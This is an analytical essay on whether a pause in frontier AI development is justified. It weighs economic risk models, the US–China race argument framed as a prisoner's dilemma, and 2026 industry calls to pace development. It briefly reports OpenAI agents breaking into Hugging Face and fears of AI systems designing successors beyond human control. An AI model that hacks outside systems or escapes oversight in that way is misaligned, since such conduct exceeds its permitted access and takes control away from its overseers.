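Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main results concern risk per year. They also model risk per step of progress, which they call transition risk, by making the hazard depend on the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. Without a policy response, faster progress lowers total risk if ζ is below 1, leaves it unchanged if ζ equals 1 and raises it if ζ is above 1. A good policy response widens the range of ζ in which speed helps, partly because they assume that one safety measure can cover many experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases works that way, but protective equipment does not, because every laboratory needs its own. They conclude that speed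 has an ambiguous effect on transition risk, and that stopping completely would be safest.

Pethokoukis leaves out the risk that comes with each step to a more powerful AI system. This is a major omission because FLI's signatories mainly feared what would happen when laboratories trained the next such system. His argument does cover some of the danger, because AI also creates risks that build up over time, for example while criminals can use a model that defenders have not yet prepared for.

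Two more of the paper's assumptions don't fit the pause well. Its main result is about speeding up all technology in balance, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that delaying one dangerous technology while supporting protective ones may well reduce risk more. They also give an example in which safety measures improve over time regardless of how fast technology advances. In that case, accelerating technology can reduce the chance of survival to zero. FLI's plan followed the same logic, since it asked laboratories to stop the largest training runs while safety research continued.

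The other assumption is that policy is optimal, or eventually becomes so. Pethokoukis includes a similar condition when he quotes his own book, which says that rich nations can solve problems as they arise "assuming adequate governance". A reader who doubts that governments will regulate AI well has less reason to expect faster progress to make people safer.

A pause can lower total risk even when danger builds up with each year that passes. At 0.5 per cent a year, waiting six months adds about 0.25 percentage points of risk. If the remaining steps would take five years and carry a total risk of 2.5 per cent, safety work during the pause would need to cut that risk by about a tenth to offset the delay. The simplest version of the model cannot show this gain because it fixes the danger at each level of technology in advance.

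In the revised paper, which makes a more moderate claim, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) find that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". They object to earlier studies that treat stagnation as perfectly safe, because risky technologies already exist. Their finding is a strong argument against permanent stagnation, but it also implies that progress can be too fast.

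### How much risk is growth worth?

Pethokoukis briefly mentions Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who reaches a more cautious conclusion. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones asks how long a society should keep using an AI that brings fast growth but might kill everyone. *American Economic Review: Insights* published the article in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*.

In Jones's first model, using the AI for T years multiplies consumption by e^(gT), where g is the growth rate, and leaves a chance e^(−δT) that humanity is still alive. Here δ is the yearly risk of extinction from the AI. Society chooses T to maximise

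e^(−δT) × u(c), with c = c₀e^(gT)

where u(c) is the wellbeing that people get from consumption c, and death counts as zero. One more year raises wellbeing by g × c × u′(c) and puts δ × u(c) at risk, u′(c) being the value of a little extra consumption. Society should stop when the two are equal, which gives the rule

u(c) ÷ (c × u′(c)) = g ÷ δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for Americans today, because policymakers' figures imply that a year of life is worth around $250,000 and average consumption is around $40,000 a year. This ratio rises as people get richer, so at some point further growth is no longer worth the risk.

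Jones works through a case with 10 per cent growth and a 1 per cent risk of extinction each year. Society should then keep using AI until a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people. Under logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. Consumption must then grow 55-fold to reach that point, which takes 40 years and carries a total extinction risk of 33 per cent.

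The answer is very different if people are more risk averse. Economists measure risk aversion with a coefficient, γ, which equals 1 in the logarithmic case. At γ = 2, society stops after 4.5 years, with consumption up 57 per cent and a total risk of 4 per cent. At γ = 3, it stops after 2.4 years, with a total risk of 2 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, society should not use the AI at all, even under logarithmic utility, because g ÷ δ is then 5, which is less than the 6 that a year of life is already worth.

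Jones calls his two risk figures "completely made up", so his model can't be used to decide whether to pause. It does show that enormous growth is a weak reason to accept even a modest chance of extinction, unless people keep gaining a lot from each increase in wealth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's optimistic result also depends on strong risk aversion. In their main model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ, the measure of risk aversion, is above 1, because otherwise people never become cautious enough.

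### Longer lives

Pethokoukis correctly reports that Jones makes an important exception for AI that helps people live longer. In a second model, Jones treats the danger as a single gamble taken when society adopts the AI. With 10 per cent growth and γ = 2, society should accept an extinction risk of up to 4.9 per cent. If the AI also halves the death rate, from 1 per cent a year to 0.5, the limit rises to 29 per cent. With γ = 3, halving the death rate raises the limit from 1.9 to 26.5 per cent.

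Extra consumption matters less to people as they get richer, but an extra year of life lets them enjoy everything they have. A person who would otherwise die of cancer may reasonably accept some danger from an AI that could cure it. Jones also treats extinction as no worse than the individual deaths it involves, so a 10 per cent chance of everyone dying is as bad as the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people think extinction is much worse than the same expected number of separate deaths, and Jones notes that they would set lower limits on the risk they would accept.

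This is the best economic argument for Pethokoukis's side, stronger than the one about productivity. But Jones compares using AI with never using it, while FLI asked for a delay. Jones mentions that it may be best to delay until the risk can be lowered.

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) notes that American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death worth $100,000 per person. The six-month delay calculated from Goldman's forecast would cost each American about $6,000. By Jones's measure, it would be worthwhile if it lowered everyone's risk of death by about 0.06 percentage points.

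If the delay also postponed Jones's halving of the death rate by six months, about one person in 400 would die who would otherwise have lived. The pause would then have to reduce the risk of extinction by roughly another 0.25 percentage points to save as many people now alive. Neither Pethokoukis's essay nor FLI's letter estimates how much six months of safety work would reduce that risk.

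## Does competition with China rule out a slowdown?

Suppose six months of safety work would have been worth the lost growth. An American pause could still have been a mistake if China had used the time to take the lead. In the 2023 essay, Pethokoukis refused to apologise for making geopolitics central to his case for progress. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The first country to reach AGI will gain a large and perhaps lasting advantage over the rest.
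2. China will not stop.
3. An American pause would therefore hand China the lead.

Eric Schmidt supplied the first premise. In a Foreign Affairs passage that Pethokoukis quoted in Faster, Please!, he wrote that AGI might be decades away, but that a country with AGI could use it to build even better AGI and so pull ahead in every other field of science and technology. He compared this to America's short period of nuclear superiority in the late 1940s. *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn't support a 6-month A.I. pause* (Prakash, 2023) reported that Schmidt also opposed the pause because he thought it would "simply benefit China". Pethokoukis's essay did not include the second premise and left open whether China would join the pause. Castro stated the premise outright in the interview below.

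Pethokoukis has since made the argument more vivid. In May 2026, as President Trump prepared an executive order on AI safety, he asked readers of *Yes, deep concern about China should influence AI policy in Washington* (Pethokoukis, 2026) to imagine that a Chinese company had unveiled the first powerful chatbot in late 2022, with American efforts a year or two behind. In that scenario, America would have had social media while China had "humanity's last invention". In July, after New York imposed a one-year moratorium on very large data centres, he wrote in Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41* that slower construction would be to the "great delight" of Chinese AI firms and the Communist Party. On 15 September he published "Losing the AGI Race to China Would Be Bad".

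### How long would a lead last?

The imagined Chinese chatbot is a good argument that it matters which country is ahead, but weaker evidence that a lead lasts. In reality, an American company came first, and its Chinese competitors soon followed. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between the two countries' best models at two to three months, down from 12 to 14 months, even though Washington was tightening its controls on chip exports at the time. It also notes that the American nuclear monopoly, which Schmidt used as a comparison, lasted only four years.

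Others expect AI to differ from earlier technologies. Thiessen (2026), in the Washington Post column *The AI danger that matters most?*, quotes Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril. Brose argues that America could always close a missile gap with the Soviet Union by building more missiles, but that a country that falls behind in AI may never catch up if each generation of AI helps to build the next.

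That argument depends on the leader keeping its methods to itself. *Let's compete with China on AI social impact* (Elgan, 2026) lists several ways American advances reach China, including open-source models, academic collaboration, theft, and distillation (training one model on another's answers). If this continues, American companies that race ahead will speed up China's progress too, and an American slowdown would also slow China. Companies that kept their best models secret would leak less, and their lead could last longer.

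A lead in models might also fall well short of dominance. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, doubts that superintelligence would let one country disable another's nuclear and cyber forces. He told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that nuclear security specialists find the idea hard to accept. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks anyone who warns of a Chinese lead to name the capability, its size and whether the other side could counter it. *'Winning' AI Arms Races* asks what the winner would do next, since beating a rival to AGI achieves little if the rival then catches up.

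Schmidt himself later co-wrote a report called "Superintelligence Strategy" with the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang. According to Pethokoukis (2025), in *Cold War lessons for an Age of Superintelligence*, the report proposes a form of deterrence in which countries sabotage any rival's attempt at total AI dominance. If rivals would do this, racing for a decisive lead could bring on the conflict it was supposed to prevent.

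Some critics reject the word "race" altogether. On CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin called the claim that China will win if America slows down "complete BS". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears to a 2017 Chinese government plan and argues that the story may misrepresent China's priorities. Sheehan says Beijing's biggest recent AI policy, "AI+", is about using AI in manufacturing, science and other industries, whereas Americans judge every development by whether AGI is close. These critics weaken the idea that the two countries are competing to reach a single goal first, but a country can fall dangerously behind even if there is no such goal.

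### The prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, yet both do better if they both cooperate than if they both refuse. The numbers below are invented. Higher is better, and America's result comes first.

| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **America slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **America races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China slows, America gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If China races, America gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. Racing is better for America in both cases, and the same holds for China, so both race and get 1 each, when they would have gotten 3 each if both had slowed.

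America does lose by slowing alone, since its payoff falls from 1 to 0. But the China argument gives no reason to refuse a slowdown by both countries, and FLI asked for a pause that included "all key actors". Astral Codex Ten's satirical dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI* makes fun of confusing the two. A supporter keeps explaining that both countries would pause, and the opponent keeps replying that China would race ahead.

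However, countries would still be tempted to cheat on an agreement. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability p, after which both countries race and get 1. Cheating is then worth 4 × (1 − p) + 1 × p on average, or 4 − 3p, while keeping the agreement is worth 3. Keeping the agreement is therefore better when p is above one-third. If successful cheating were worth 40 instead of 4, inspectors would have to catch about 95 per cent of cheats. So if Schmidt is right about the size of the prize, a reciprocal slowdown is still worth having but much harder to secure.

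The table also assumes that both governments consider an unrestrained race dangerous. Someone who thinks the danger is small, as Pethokoukis has suggested it is, may prefer fast progress in both countries to a slowdown in both. That person faces no dilemma, and competition with China is only an extra reason to carry on. A government that feared losing control of its own AI might instead prefer a joint slowdown even to racing alone. To slow down, it would then need only good evidence that the other side had stopped.

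### Would China agree, and could anyone check?

Computing power is the obvious thing for inspectors to measure, but the same chips can train a new model or run an existing one for customers. An agreement that limited only training would therefore require inspectors to know what the chips were doing as well as how many there were. They would also have to detect violations quickly. If America's lead is two to three months, a violation that went unnoticed for that long could erase it. A commenter on *Contain and verify the endgame of US China AI competition* mentions trusted data centres, where each country could make claims about its AGI work that the other could check. The commenter also thinks poor security and espionage might make verification easier.

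The evidence about China's intentions is mixed. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that Chinese companies take AGI and self-improving AI more seriously than most people believe. He said they see themselves as fast followers who can borrow American work on alignment (making AI do what its developers intend). That would give them little reason to slow down first. On the eve of a September White House meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, Rapley (2026) suggested in *America and China are stuck in different AI races* that Xi might tell Americans worried about their own AI to do something about it.

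The two governments could both favour restraint and still fail to agree on terms. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, so America should be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual one. Supporters of a slowdown in Washington, however, usually want to keep America's lead. In June the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) saw little sign of an arms control agreement on AI. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, thought that neither country was ready to slow down but that they had plenty to talk about.

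"China will not stop" therefore reasonably describes what China is doing now, but it is a poor guide to how China would answer a serious offer. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued in September that key groups might not even discuss a slowdown until one of the two governments showed interest. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, also questioned whether China drives American companies, since the fiercest pressure on them seems to come from one another.

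In the newsletter issue of 23 May 2025, Pethokoukis had already urged the AI powers to tell each other as soon as possible what they expected from AGI and how they might act once it arrived. He drew this lesson from the Cold War, when Nikita Khrushchev could not sleep for days after his first full nuclear briefing and American presidents were just as frightened, yet both sides kept misjudging each other. Pethokoukis also admitted that, as far as he knew, nobody had a proven method for aligning an AI smarter than people, and he supported public funding for research on the problem.

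He was not asking for a slowdown. In the same issue, he rejected "a preemptive pause of indeterminate length", and he thought economic and military incentives would make any slowdown hard to achieve. But a reciprocal slowdown would have to begin with talks like these.

### The industry asks for a slower pace

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They feared that AI systems might start designing their own successors faster than anyone could understand or control. They said the world lacked the tools to slow such work, and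 asked the American government to support an international effort to build them. They did not ask any company to slow down yet.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that the signatories said no laboratory could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure." Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording. He had not signed FLI's 2023 letter.

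Amodei went further on 12 September in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". Under his plan, as described in *The Week AI Asked Itself to Slow Down* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic would give outside evaluators permanent access equal to an employee's and let them publish their findings. Democracies would coordinate a slower pace, and governments would protect companies that slowed down together from antitrust law, which normally forbids such agreements between competitors.

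Amodei accepted much of the China argument. In passages that Bauschard quotes and summarises, he warned that a Chinese lead would let projects tied to the Communist Party "militarily dominate democracies", and concluded that democracies could slow down only by as much as they were ahead. If their lead is two to three months, as the Asia Society estimates, that limit would rule out the six-month pause that FLI had requested.

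Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, thinks America has room for a larger slowdown. He would limit the computing power that laboratories use for research while letting them continue to deploy AI. In his view, America's real advantage is that it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, rather than its research lead of a few months. That advantage evidently hasn't kept Chinese models far behind, but it should still let America run much more AI than China can, which may matter more to the American economy and military than having a slightly better model.

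Parekh (2026) reports in *'All Together Now' in AI* that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed Amodei's call within a day. Two days earlier, Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most AI chips, had opposed a slowdown. Trump called the idea a hoax. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters". Leavy (2026) argues in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that the plan would help China. This objection applies more to Amodei's plan than to FLI's, because Amodei was willing for democracies to slow down without China, though only as far as their lead allowed.

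In November Amodei outlined legislation in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". Laboratories would have to assess their risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators, and the government could block dangerous training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. One wait would use up most or all of a two-to-three-month lead, so repeated waits would be hard to sustain unless China did something similar. Amodei still opposed a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

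### A new forecast from Pethokoukis

Pethokoukis responded to the July statement the day after it appeared, and summarised his post in *FP! Week In Review #43* (Pethokoukis, 2026). He favoured continued AI progress and had long doubted that governments would do much to delay it, partly because of political polarisation, AI's enormous promise and competition with China. He also did not expect companies to hold back without government leadership. Now he wondered whether the warnings from chief executives, the backlash against data centres, the OpenAI hack and further collective letters might produce an intentional slowdown. He offered this as a theory worth considering, one that could explain why forecasters on Metaculus and Kalshi kept pushing back their dates for AGI despite so much news of rapid progress.

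Pethokoukis had come to think a slowdown more likely, but his September commentary on losing the AGI race gives no sign that he opposed one any less. In July he had listed competition with China among his reasons for thinking a slowdown unlikely. If governments and companies might coordinate despite that competition, he can rely less on the difficulty of a joint slowdown and needs to explain more fully why one would be undesirable.

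His colleagues at AEI disagreed about what to do. The day after his September commentary, the institute carried *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* by Hal Brands, who writes on foreign policy and great-power rivalry. Brands argued that if America considers pausing or pacing frontier AI, it must also seriously seek reciprocal restraint from China. He shares Pethokoukis's concern about the rivalry but treats Chinese restraint as a goal for American policy, while opponents of a slowdown usually assume there will be none.

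Nine days later, Howell (2026) told AI leaders in *Should Governments Regulate an AI Model Development Slowdown?* to find solutions themselves instead of passing the problem to politicians. That is sound advice about safeguards a company can adopt alone, such as watching its own test agents more closely. It is less helpful on pace, because the companies had asked for government help to escape a race that none of them could safely leave on its own. In December, Howell (2026) wrote in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* that frontier developers could not and should not be expected to manage the risks alone, and that the industries using AI needed equal attention. Precautions by those industries avoid the prisoner's dilemma, since a hospital that secures its systems is better off whatever China does.
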